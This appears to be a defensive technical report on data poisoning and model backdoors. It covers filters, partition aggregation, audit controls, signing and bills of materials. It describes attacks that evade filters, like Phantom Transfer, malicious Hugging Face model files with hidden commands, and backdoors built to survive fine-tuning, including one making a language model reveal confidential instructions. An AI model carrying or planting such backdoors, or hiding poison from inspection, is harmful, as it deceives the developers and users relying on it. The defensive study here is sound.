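The most direct defence is to find and remove poisoned examples before training. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that work on the data. One looked for unusual word frequencies, and another used a language model to judge the examples. They tried these two with and without detailed knowledge of the attack. For comparison, they also tested them on clean data and on attacks from earlier research.

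| Training data | Share that the word filter flagged | Share that the model judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Older backdoor attack, without detailed knowledge | 100% | 100% |
| Older attack using innocent-looking facts about food, with detailed knowledge | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, without detailed knowledge | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer, with detailed knowledge | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

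The filters worked well against some older attacks but flagged poisoned examples from Phantom Transfer about as rarely as clean ones. Another defence used a different model to rewrite every answer in the training data. With GPT-4.1 Mini, this reduced the share of answers that named Ronald Reagan as a favourite from 78% to 24%, but the corresponding figure for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Even a classifier trained on examples of the poison stopped only one of the four versions of the attack it was tested against.

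These results are strong evidence that a supplier should not rely on data filters alone. They are weaker evidence about small amounts of poisoned data, because every example in the main datasets was poisoned, which few attackers could arrange. The researchers also did not test whether people reading the data would notice what the filters missed.

Other filters do better against other attacks. *TraceGuard* (2026), which covers data combining media such as pictures and text, reports catching 92.13% of poisoned examples when half the data was poisoned. The attack succeeded 4.40% of the time against a model trained on the remaining data. The filter removed half the dataset, so it must also have discarded about 8% of the clean examples. According to the paper, its rules can miss small amounts of poison, or remove a lot of clean data to catch it.

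Small amounts of poisoned data are hard to find with a filter that also flags clean data. Suppose the camera supplier has a million pictures, 250 of them poisoned, and its filter catches 90% of poisoned pictures and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It will flag 225 poisoned pictures and about 10,000 clean ones. Only about one in 45 flagged pictures will be poisoned, and an employee reviewing them may not recognise it, since poisoned pictures can have correct labels. The 25 poisoned pictures that the filter misses may be too few to plant a backdoor, but an attacker who added 2,500 would still get about 250 past the filter.

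To support Ben's rating, the supplier would therefore have to report which attacks it tested and how often the filter flags clean data, as well as what share of the poisoned data the filter catches and how much poisoned data still changes the model when the filter is used.

### Looking for a backdoor in the trained model

An engineer can also look for a backdoor after training. In a trigger search, a program tries to find a small change that makes the model give the same wrong answer for many different inputs. For the camera's classifier, the program might look for a patch that makes the classifier label almost any stop sign as a speed-limit sign. A patch found this way may be the attacker's trigger, or it may exploit an ordinary weakness in a clean classifier. A search for small patches could also miss other triggers, such as a slight tint across the whole picture.

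A hidden trigger is easier to find if similar inputs produce some of the hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues tried strings that resembled their triggers, and the models mostly behaved normally, so a tester who came close would have noticed little. Draganov and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Ronald Reagan. Questions that mentioned the United States also produced some of this effect, which could have given a tester a clue. Neither experiment measured how often a trigger search would succeed.

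Another approach is to inspect activations, the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. The poisoned pictures with yellow squares might produce different activations from pictures of genuine speed-limit signs, even though both have the label "speed limit". A program could then separate the two groups and remove the suspicious one.

Phantom Transfer tested four methods of this kind, including activation clustering, which groups examples by a model's internal representations of them. The attack still succeeded in 30% to 82% of trials after filtering, depending on the method and the subject. But the representations came from a separate model, not the one trained on the poisoned data. The result is therefore evidence against using these methods to filter data, but much weaker evidence against inspecting the poisoned model itself. The paper suggests comparing a model's activations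 before and after fine-tuning, but does not test this.

When the finished models were questioned directly, an automated judge reported a problem in every evaluation of models poisoned without a trigger, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questions worked substantially worse on models poisoned with a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing program that holds longer conversations with a model, hardly distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one, with or without a trigger.

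### Training again on clean data

More training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In the language-switching experiment, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed with clean ones. In the experiment with company preferences, clean training removed most of the effect from the larger models. But the backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter agent barely changed, with a success rate of 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. A supplier that relies on further training therefore has to measure the result for its own model, and it can do so directly only for backdoors whose triggers it knows.

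The supplier can also train a new model from scratch without the poisoned data. This should remove a backdoor that entered only through that data, but the supplier must know which data to leave out. The provenance records that ETSI requires for public data could help identify it. Routine monthly retraining on the same poisoned pictures would not help, because each new classifier could learn the backdoor again.

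### Letting separately trained models vote

Partition aggregation limits the influence of poisoned data without finding it. The supplier divides its training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and classifies every new picture by their vote. Levine and Feizi (2020) proved in *Deep Partition Aggregation* how many changes to the training data such a vote can tolerate.

Suppose there are 1,000 classifiers. For a particular picture, 620 vote for "stop sign", 300 for "speed limit" and 80 for the other labels. An attacker who inserts one picture into the training data affects only one part, and therefore at most one classifier. In the worst case, this classifier changes its vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", and the lead falls by two. If *n*₁ is the number of votes for the winner and *n*₂ the number for the runner-up, the guarantee covers

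*r* = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

changes, where the brackets mean rounding down. The term *t* depends on the rule for ties. Each label has a number, and in a tie the lower number wins. If "stop sign" has the lower number, *t* is 0 and the guarantee covers (620 − 300)/2 = 160 inserted pictures. If "speed limit" has the lower number, *t* is 1 and the guarantee covers 159, because the 160th could produce a tie that "speed limit" would win. With more than two labels, the supplier must make this calculation for each rival label and use the smallest result.

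The guarantee covers deleted pictures as well as inserted ones. An altered picture counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so a guarantee of 160 covers 80 altered pictures. The proof requires that each picture's part depend only on the picture and its label. Otherwise, inserting one picture could move many others to different parts and affect several classifiers. The proof also requires that training on the same data always produce the same classifier.

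Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image datasets. They also tested a variant for attacks that change only labels. The table gives the number of changes to the training data that they could guarantee protection against for at least half the test images.

| Pictures | Inserted or deleted pictures | Changed labels, with the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Over 500 | Over 600 |
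| Small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 9 | Over 300 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

The traffic-sign dataset is closest to the camera supplier's case. It has 43 types of sign and about 1,000 pictures of each, so 20 inserted pictures are about 0.05% of the total. The variant for labels would suit the case of a bribed annotator, but it assumes that the pictures themselves are trustworthy.

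The method can also protect against backdoors. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), this assumes that the trigger would not fool classifiers trained on unpoisoned data. If the trigger is a yellow square on a stop sign, the supplier would have to count the votes on the picture with the square, because a large majority on the same sign without it would not be enough. The guarantee covers only whether the vote can change, so it can apply to a wrong answer.

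The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each classifier learns from only a small part of the data. On handwritten digits, the variant for labels was right over 93% of the time, but an ordinary neural network can exceed 99%. If the supplier divided 43,000 traffic-sign pictures among 1,000 classifiers, each would have only 43 pictures, or about one for each type of sign. Using fewer classifiers would give each one more pictures, but the guarantee would hold against fewer inserted pictures. With 50 classifiers, even a unanimous vote cannot guarantee the result against more than 25.

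The supplier must also run every classifier on every picture. With 50 classifiers of the original size, the camera would need about 50 times as much computation, which may be too much for a small chip in a car. Training need not take much more computation overall, since each picture goes to only one classifier. But in the variant for labels, each classifier trains on all the pictures and only some of the labels, so training takes more computation too.

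*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each example in several classifiers, which can increase the guarantee. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the more clean examples a task requires, the fewer poisoned ones any method can tolerate in a dataset of a given size. If this is true, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, provided that its classifiers learn as efficiently as possible from their data. That guarantee could still be too small for the camera supplier, which would need at least 500 classifiers, even if they all agreed, to guarantee a label against 250 inserted pictures with the original method.

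## What an auditor can check in a training-data pipeline

Filters can miss poisoned pictures, and a vote among separately trained classifiers lowers accuracy. The camera supplier therefore also needs to make it hard for anyone to get poisoned pictures into its training data. Auditors can help more with this, because most of the measures leave records. Suppose they visit the training team and follow a batch of 20,000 purchased road-sign pictures to the classifier in the car.

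Two documents suggest what an auditor might ask for. *AI Data Security* (2025) is guidance from America's National Security Agency and five other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies. *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025) is a standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and its Standardization Administration. It covers generative AI services, so it does not apply to the classifier, but one of its annexes lists in unusual detail the records an assessor should sample.

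### Choosing and collecting the data

The usual control on sources is a list of approved suppliers and datasets. For the purchased batch, an auditor would ask for the contract, the seller's account of where the pictures came from, and a record that somebody at the camera supplier had reviewed it. The Chinese standard forbids using purchased data if the seller cannot give commitments, with supporting material, about its source, quality and safety. Under its annex, assessors check at least 10% of purchase records.

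Requiring approval for datasets can stop an engineer from using one that a stranger recently uploaded. It is less effective when a reputable seller doesn't know that its data is poisoned. The NSA suggests requiring sellers to certify that their data is free from "known compromised data", but a seller could sign this in good faith before anyone had discovered the poisoning. Approval also does little to protect against poisoning in a public collection that accepts pictures from anyone, because the supplier approves the collection, not each contributor.

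When the pictures arrive, a program should record the source, the time and a hash of each file. For data that a company collects itself, the Chinese annex requires assessors to sample at least 1,000 items and look for such records. If a dataset contains only web addresses, pictures downloaded from them count as collected by the company, so the company cannot rely on the records of whoever compiled the list.

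Comparing the pictures with the publisher's hashes blocks the expired-domain attack described earlier. It does not help with pages crawled directly from the web, because no curated original exists to hash. For such data, NSA suggests looking for consensus. A developer might trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which an attacker would then have to alter. This rule would also discard most original photographs, including those of a new sign design that few sites have shown yet. NSA advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly.

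### What a hash shows

Suppose the supplier computes the SHA-256 hash of a file on 3 May and again on 1 December. If the hashes match, the file is, for practical purposes, the same as it was in May. If they differ, the file has changed, though perhaps by only one pixel. Neither result shows whether the file was harmless in May.

Hash checks detect only changes made after the supplier computed the first hash, so an auditor should find out when that was and who could edit the data before then. For example, if the supplier first hashed the data on 3 May, later checks would miss 250 labels that an annotator changed on 2 May but would detect labels that an intruder changed on 4 May.

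An auditor can also check which files the hashes cover. Many datasets keep the pictures in one folder and the labels in a separate table. If the supplier hashes only the pictures, somebody could relabel every stop sign without changing any hash. An intruder who can write to both the data and the list of hashes can replace both. A digital signature on the list makes this harder, because the intruder also needs the signing key. But a valid signature shows only that someone used the key, and its owner may never have looked at the pictures.

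An auditor can test this control by choosing 50 files, recomputing their hashes and comparing them with the signed list. This takes a few minutes and nobody has to look at the pictures, so the supplier could allow the test even if it withholds them for privacy reasons.

### Labelling

The main control on labelling is separation of duties, where one person labels a picture and another reviews the label. GB/T 45654-2025 requires this, and under its annex assessors confirm it in at least ten sets of task records. The standard also requires a manual spot check of every batch of ordinary labels. The camera supplier's auditor would ask who labelled and who reviewed each picture, and what the spot checks found.

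Reviewing a small share of the labels can expose a bribed annotator, but only if the supplier analyses the results. Suppose 40 annotators label 25,000 pictures each, and one of them deliberately mislabels 250 stop signs. Reviewers who check 5% of all labels will see about 12 of these. If 1% of honest labels are also wrong, the reviewers will also see about 500 ordinary mistakes, and will probably correct the 12 without suspecting anything. If the supplier counts mistakes by annotator, the bribed one will stand out, with about 25 in his reviewed labels compared with an average of 12 or 13 for his colleagues.

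Label review does not catch clean-label poisoning, because the labels are correct. It also fails if the annotator and the reviewer collude. An attacker could mislabel only ambiguous images, such as signs half covered in snow, and the reviewer would have no specification to prove the labels wrong.

### Storage and version history

After labelling, only a few people should be able to change the data. ETSI requires developers to have dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that enforce separation and least privilege (each account has only the access it needs). An auditor can compare the accounts with write access against the people who need it, and check whether any of those accounts belong to people who have left the company.

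The NSA recommends keeping the data's history in a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. Anyone who permanently crops a picture or corrects a label adds a new version and signs it. An auditor might pick 20 changes and ask who made each one and why. If the supplier later discovers poisoned pictures, it can return to an earlier version, as long as it can tell which version was clean.

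These controls keep out people without permission and make it harder for people with permission to hide what they did. But an employee with write access can still add poisoned pictures under his own name, and an intruder can add them under the employee's name. Requiring a second person to approve each change would help, unless the intruder also has the approver's account, as in LiteLLM's early explanation of the October attack.

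### Filtering and assembly

The auditor would want to know which version of the filter the supplier used, how many pictures it removed, and how well it performed in tests against known attacks. The NSA considers it impractical at present to prescribe precise filtering methods, but wants providers to offer evidence, such as test results, that theirs are effective. That is reasonable while the research is unsettled, but it leaves the auditor without a pass mark. A filter may stop attacks like those in the supplier's tests and miss others, as several filters missed the Phantom Transfer attack. The supplier should also control changes to the filter's rules, because anyone who can edit them can exempt their own pictures.

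The supplier then assembles the remaining pictures into a dataset. The most useful record of this step is a manifest, a file that lists every picture with its label, source and hash. An auditor can check whether the number of pictures in the manifest matches the totals from the earlier steps. If the supplier collected 1,200,000 pictures, its filter removed 150,000 and a search for duplicates removed another 50,000, the manifest should list 1,000,000. If it lists 1,000,250, somebody may have added pictures that bypassed the earlier steps.

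If an attacker swaps pictures one for one, counting the pictures will not reveal the change, but comparing their hashes with the ledger will. Neither check catches poisoned pictures that came from an approved source through the normal process, because their records are complete and accurate at every step.

The NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data, but later experiments by Souly and colleagues give reason to doubt this advice.

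### The training run

Before training starts, a program should verify the dataset's signature and hashes. If the check fails, NSA recommends aborting the run and auditing the whole database. The training log should record the hash of the manifest, the version of the training code, the starting parameters, the settings, the person who started the run, and the hash of the finished classifier. An auditor can then trace the classifier in a car back to the individual pictures used to train it.

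According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, ETSI's specification for AI computing platforms, TS 104 033, covers logs that resist alteration or deletion and a Model Bill of Materials. The latter is a verifiable record of how a model was developed and trained.

The check before training prevents anyone from substituting a different dataset after approval. It does not detect poisoned data in the approved dataset or a backdoor in the starting parameters. An attacker could also change the training code, unless the supplier verifies that too.

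The log may be most valuable after an incident. If somebody reports doctored pictures in a public collection, the supplier can look up which classifiers it trained on them and which cars received those classifiers. An auditor can test this by naming a picture and asking the supplier which released classifiers it trained on that picture. The answer depends on the log being accurate and complete. Repeating the training run is an imperfect way to check the log, because training on parallel processors often produces slightly different parameters each time.

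### Random inspection

The remaining option is to look at the data itself. Suppose a dataset has *N* documents, *k* of them poisoned, and an inspector examines *n* documents at random. If he recognises a poisoned document with probability *r* when he sees one, each inspection has a chance of *kr*/*N* of finding poison. The chance that all *n* inspections find nothing is about (1 − *kr*/*N*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one poisoned document is

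P ≈ 1 − exp(−*nkr*/*N*)

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple backdoor. If a dataset of 100 million documents contains that many, an inspector who examines 4,000 documents and recognises poison every time has about a 1% chance of finding any. A 95% chance requires about 1.2 million inspections, which would find about three poisoned documents on average (*nkr*/*N* ≈ 3). At 30 seconds each, these inspections would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years for one person. Finding three of the 250 would be a reason to search further, but it would not clean the dataset.

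| Documents | Poisoned | Inspected | Chance of recognising a poisoned one | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 250 | 4,000 | 100% | 1% |
| 100 million | 250 | 1.2 million | 100% | 95% |
| 100 million | 250 | 1.2 million | 10% | 26% |
| 1 million | 250 | 4,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 1 million | 250 | 4,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 million | 250 | 12,000 | 100% | 95% |

The camera supplier is better off than a developer of large language models, because the same number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share of its million pictures. But the result depends heavily on *r*. A clear picture of a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is easy to spot, but in a clean-label attack *r* may be close to zero, and inspecting more pictures then hardly helps. The NSA warns of subtle edits that "appear valid to human reviewers" but affect the model.

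An inspector who checks 4,000 documents and finds no poison can say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.075% of the dataset is poisoned, provided he would have recognised any poison among them. In a dataset of 100 million documents, there could still be about 75,000 poisoned ones, 300 times as many as in the example.

### Targeted inspection

Targeted inspection works better than random inspection when the inspector can identify a part of the data with a higher proportion of poisoned documents than the whole dataset. If that part has *M* documents and contains a fraction *s* of all the poisoned ones, the exponent becomes −*nskr*/*M*, and each inspection is *sN*/*M* times as productive as under random inspection.

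Suppose a training set of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, all from one contributor who supplied 50,000 documents. An auditor who knows to check that contributor needs to inspect about 600 of those documents, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document. Sampling the whole training set at random would take about 1.2 million inspections for the same chance. If only half the poisoned documents came from that contributor, the auditor would need to inspect about 1,200 of the contributor's documents.

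An inspector might use the pipeline's records to decide where to look first, starting with new contributors, pictures that changed since the last release, or the annotator who made 25 mistakes. NSA also recommends programs that detect statistically unusual data. The filter in the earlier example flagged 225 poisoned pictures and about 10,000 clean ones. An inspector would need to check about 140 of those flagged pictures to have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned picture, compared with 12,000 pictures chosen at random.

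Targeted inspection has no advantage over random inspection if the filter flags poisoned data no more often than clean data, and it does worse if most of the poison is outside the flagged data. An attacker who knows that auditors examine new contributors can use an old account. Auditors should therefore spend some of their time on a random sample. They should also be careful with the NSA's suggestion that abrupt changes in a model's behaviour point to an attack and gradual ones to natural drift in the data, since an unused backdoor may cause neither.

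### The Chinese sampling rules

China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, requires companies to manually check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training dataset, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. Companies must also check at least 10% of the data with keywords, classification models and similar tools, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. They may hire a third party for the assessment or do it themselves, in which case the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the assessment must sign the report.

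GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, keeps these numbers but applies them separately to each type of data, such as text or images. It also moves them into an annex of reference methods, while its main text requires companies to filter all their training data.

An item is unacceptable if it contains any of 31 listed risks, which include incitement to subvert state power, pornography, discrimination, copyright infringement and the disclosure of trade secrets. Poisoning is not on the list, although the entry on "false and harmful information" could cover some poisoned data, such as invented medical advice. According to a translator's note to the English version, TC260's text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate sabotage.

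A random sample of 4,000 items works well for finding common kinds of unacceptable content. If 5% of a dataset is unacceptable, the sample will contain about 200 such items. The rule allows 160, so the dataset will fail more than 99% of the time.

With 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, the manual sample has a 1% chance of including any of them, as calculated above. The 10% sample will contain about 25, but a keyword list for the 31 risks is unlikely to flag an ordinary sentence with an odd trigger phrase in it. Even if the tools flagged all 25, the dataset would pass, because the 98% rule allows 200,000 unacceptable documents in a sample of ten million.

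The rule on sources has the same limitation. A company may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or, in the official phrase, "unhealthy". If the 250 poisoned documents were the only bad ones in a source, they would exceed this limit only if the source had fewer than 5,000 documents and the checkers counted the poisoned ones as illegal or unhealthy.

Unlike the 2024 document, the 2025 standard deals with backdoors separately. It requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by fine-tuning. Assessors check that the company has a technical plan and records of the inspections, but the annex sets no detection rate, so a company with a poor detection method could still produce the required plan and records. A companion standard, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial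 Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, may contain more detail. The Chinese authorities issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the draft, had not found a public copy of the full text.

### ETSI's data-quality metrics

ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) defines 18 metrics, including completeness, accuracy, lineage and label quality. The technical report recommends turning these definitions into a formal specification and developing standard test methods.

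The metric called integrity sounds the most relevant to poisoning. ETSI's definition includes freedom from unauthorised changes, but the formula does not measure this:

integrity = (completeness + accuracy + consistency) / 3 × 100%

In this formula, completeness is the share of expected values that are present, accuracy is the share of values that meet criteria such as a permitted range, and consistency is the share of records that follow the dataset's rules. ETSI's example has ten customer records, with faults such as a missing age, an age of 150, an invalid email address and a duplicate entry, and an integrity score of 91%.

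A dataset can score 100% even if it contains 250 pictures of stop signs with yellow squares, all labelled "speed limit". Each record is complete because it has a picture, a label and a date, and it counts as valid because "speed limit" is one of the four permitted labels. The pictures must also not be duplicates or break any other rule. The score would fall if an employee forgot to enter some dates, but it might not if an attacker replaced all the pictures with others in the right format.

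ETSI's separate accuracy metric compares values with the truth, so it would count the false labels as errors if the supplier had a trusted reference for every picture. Even then, 250 false labels in a million would reduce accuracy only from 100% to 99.975%, a drop that ordinary labelling mistakes would easily hide. The uniqueness metric might reveal an attacker who uploaded the same picture many times.

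Markovic (2026) reports in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that the working group tried the metrics on two public datasets. Sensor readings from aircraft engines did well. An American census dataset did worse. About 31% of the men in it but only 11% of the women were classed as high earners, and a combination of age, race, sex and country was enough to identify some individuals. A company would want to know about both problems before training a model on the data, but neither is a sign of tampering. If a score dropped suddenly, the camera supplier's auditor could reasonably make a targeted inspection, but a high score would not be a good reason to inspect fewer pictures.

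## Models and datasets obtained from others

Suppose the camera supplier downloads a pre-trained image model from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models, instead of training its classifier from scratch. It fine-tunes the model on the 20,000 road-sign pictures it bought and runs the result in the camera with open-source libraries. Other organisations have now done most of the work that shaped the classifier, and the supplier's own records start only when it receives their files.

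A model the supplier downloads can be compromised in three ways. The file may contain malicious code that attacks the engineer's computer without changing the classifier's answers. Someone may have replaced the genuine file in storage or in transit. Or the file may be exactly what the publisher released but already have a backdoor in its weights, which make up most of a model's parameters.

### Malicious code in a model file

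Many Python programs save models in the pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. The program that loads the file follows these instructions, and an attacker can add one that runs any command. According to Smith and Ingram, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024 that exploited this weakness, and more turned up in early 2025 despite new defences.

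Safer formats, such as safetensors, hold only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading the file does not run code from it. An auditor can check that the supplier's loading script rejects other formats. Checking that the libraries are up to date is not enough, because an updated library may still accept older files. Keras, a library for building neural networks, gained a safe mode after version 2.12, but Smith and Ingram point out that it still loads older model files in the old way, so an attacker can supply one of those.

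A safe format protects only the loading step. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that a researcher named Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the campaign that Düzgün studied most closely, the attackers used GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer, and appended a Windows program after the weights. Software that loads the model ignores that part of the file, so the model worked normally. The attackers also changed the chat template, the text that arranges a user's messages for the model, so that every answer began with a command. Chatting with the model did not infect the user's computer, but running the command extracted the hidden program, which could steal browser passwords and record keystrokes. Three of the repositories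 belonged to another campaign, aimed at AI agents that can run commands without asking a person.

The attackers first uploaded the model on 14 November 2026 and changed the template on 26 November, according to GIGAZINE's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a Japanese news report. A company that read the template on 20 November would have found nothing wrong with it, approved the repository, and could have downloaded the dangerous version a week later under the same approval. An approval should therefore identify one version by its hash. A scanner could have detected even the first version by looking for data after the end of the weights, and Düzgün has released a tool that does this without running the model.

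Malware can also be in a script distributed with the model. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer identified a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attackers had copied the genuine description almost word for word and added a script that downloaded a password stealer. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run it to treat the whole computer as compromised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. For the camera supplier, such an attack could expose the passwords to its training data.

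The fake repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, but HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated the download count. Later that year, attackers advertising fake game cheats gave their own GitHub pages about 340,000 stars, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. They also set up 3,501 demonstration pages on Hugging Face that sent visitors to malware hosted elsewhere. Because attackers can fake popularity, a supplier should not treat it as a reason to approve a model.

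Libraries carry similar risks. In late 2022 attackers uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI. Test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, relied on a genuine package of the same name in a separate index. Smith and Ingram explain that the standard installation program gave PyPI priority, so it could install the attackers' package, which sent them usernames, system settings and files. The attackers did not need to break into PyTorch. In the attacks on LiteLLM described earlier, the malware was in the genuine package, so checking the name would not have helped.

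### What a signature on a model shows

Digital signatures help detect replaced files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model, including the configuration files, signs the list of hashes with a private key, and stores the signature in a separate file. The camera supplier recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one parameter since the publisher signed.

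The supplier must also specify whose signature it expects. The attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed their files under their own name, and the signature would have been valid. Only a user who required OpenAI's signature would have noticed the problem. An auditor can read the supplier's verification script to see which identity it requires and what it does if the model has no signature.

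Like the hashes of a dataset, a signature does not reveal changes made before it was created. In OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from which training later resumed. A signature added after training would still have verified. A trigger search can sometimes find a clue that a model is malicious, so Maruseac slightly overstates the problem when he says that nobody can tell from the weights, but he is right that a signature is no substitute for an inspection.

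Version 1.0 of the signing software came out in April 2025 and version 1.1 around October. In the July 2026 podcast, Maruseac expected version 1.2 soon. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, another site for sharing models, has built signing into its upload program. Maruseac hopes that libraries such as PyTorch will eventually check signatures before loading a model, which would protect users who never run the check themselves.

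The signature stops being useful when the camera supplier changes the model. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, and so does storing them in 8 bits for the camera's chip, so the hashes no longer match the publisher's list. The supplier has to sign the new files and record which model they came from. Version 2 of the format is meant to hold several signed statements together, such as a statement that one model is a compressed copy of another. The developers have not settled the design. They considered putting each statement on its own line, but somebody could then delete a line they wanted to hide.

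### Build provenance under SLSA

A signature identifies who released a file but does not necessarily show how they made it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification for recording how a file was made. The current version, 1.2, was released in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025).

The SLSA specification has three levels for the build, the step that turns source code into a finished package. At level 1, the producer supplies a record of how it built the package. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record, which helps users detect tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened build service, to protect against tampering during the build. SLSA cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which attackers compromised the build system so that it inserted malicious code into every build. Version 1.2 also has levels for how a producer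 controls its source code.

A supplier that accepted only packages from PyTorch's own build system would have rejected the fake torchtriton. But the same check would not have caught the October attack on LiteLLM, because LiteLLM's own pipeline built the malicious version.

SLSA assumes that people can analyse source code. If reviewers have read the code, and the record shows that the finished program was built from it, their findings apply to the program too. This reasoning is much weaker for a learned component. Even if a record correctly identified the training program, the starting parameters and the dataset, a reviewer who read all of them could not work out how the classifier would treat a stop sign with a yellow square on it.

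A package's level also does not cover the packages it depends on. The supplier could build its camera software at level 3 around a downloaded model with no build record. SLSA recommends judging each dependency separately, and its developers are working on separate levels for dependencies. SLSA does not claim to protect against a producer who deliberately releases malicious software.

### Bills of materials for AI

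A bill of materials lists what a product contains. For the classifier, it would include the pre-trained model, the purchased pictures and the software libraries, with the version of each. Two formats are in common use, CycloneDX and SPDX. Version 1.7 of CycloneDX became an international standard in December 2025 with Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). SPDX (2026) published a release candidate of version 3.1 for testing in January, and SPDX's *News & Announcements* had listed no final version by 9 September. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists updates to the parts of the format that describe AI models and datasets.

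OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, shows how to write an entry for Qwen-7B, a language model on Hugging Face. The entry names Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer and Hugging Face as the supplier, and identifies the version by a hash of the repository's state. A company with a similar entry for the malicious GGUF files could tell whether it had downloaded them before or after the attackers changed the template.

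The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies agreed in May 2026 on what a bill of materials for AI should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) sorts the entries into seven groups: the list itself, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance. The entries for a model include its producer, its hash and any earlier model it came from. Those for a dataset include its hash, its source, and how people collected and labelled the data. None of this is mandatory, and anyone compiling the list without access to the model file should enter its hash as unknown. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's separate *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026), which covers all software including AI, advises buyers to request such lists from their suppliers.

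The producer usually writes the list, so a buyer has to decide whether to believe it. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, objects that CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's history without cryptographic verification. The G7 entries do include the author's signature, but this only shows who wrote the list. Another G7 entry covers security certifications related to the model or system. A publisher might put its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate there, and a hurried buyer could mistake it for a certificate for the model.

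Like the training log, bills of materials are most useful after somebody discovers poisoned data. Maruseac describes a program called GUAC that could automatically find every model trained on a given dataset, provided that the bills include the datasets behind each downloaded model. Many publishers do not disclose those datasets in enough detail for the supplier to list them, so a search could miss affected models.

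### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

A model from an honest publisher with a valid signature can still contain a backdoor if somebody poisoned its training data. The backdoor may remain even after the camera supplier fine-tunes the model on clean pictures. In the experiments described earlier, further training removed most of the poison's effect from some models and almost none from others. An attacker who expects fine-tuning can also design the backdoor to survive it.

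*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tests INFUSE, a backdoor attack designed to survive fine-tuning, on models that control robots. The attacker finds the parts of the model that change little during fine-tuning, then plants the backdoor only in those parts. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), the attacker chooses a trigger so that learning the backdoor changes the model in similar ways to learning the ordinary task. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and it makes a language model reveal its confidential instructions.

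| Model and attack | Later training on clean data | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robot control, INFUSE | Fine-tuning, two sets of simulated tasks | 95.3% and 91.7% |
| Robot control, INFUSE | Fine-tuning, real robots | 79.8% |
| Robot control, earlier attack (BadVLA) | Fine-tuning, real robots | 36.6% |
| Language model, specially chosen trigger | Mathematics and programming | 67% |
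| Language model, specially chosen trigger | The same, plus examples of the original task | 100% |
| Language model, length trigger | Classifying news articles | About 40% |

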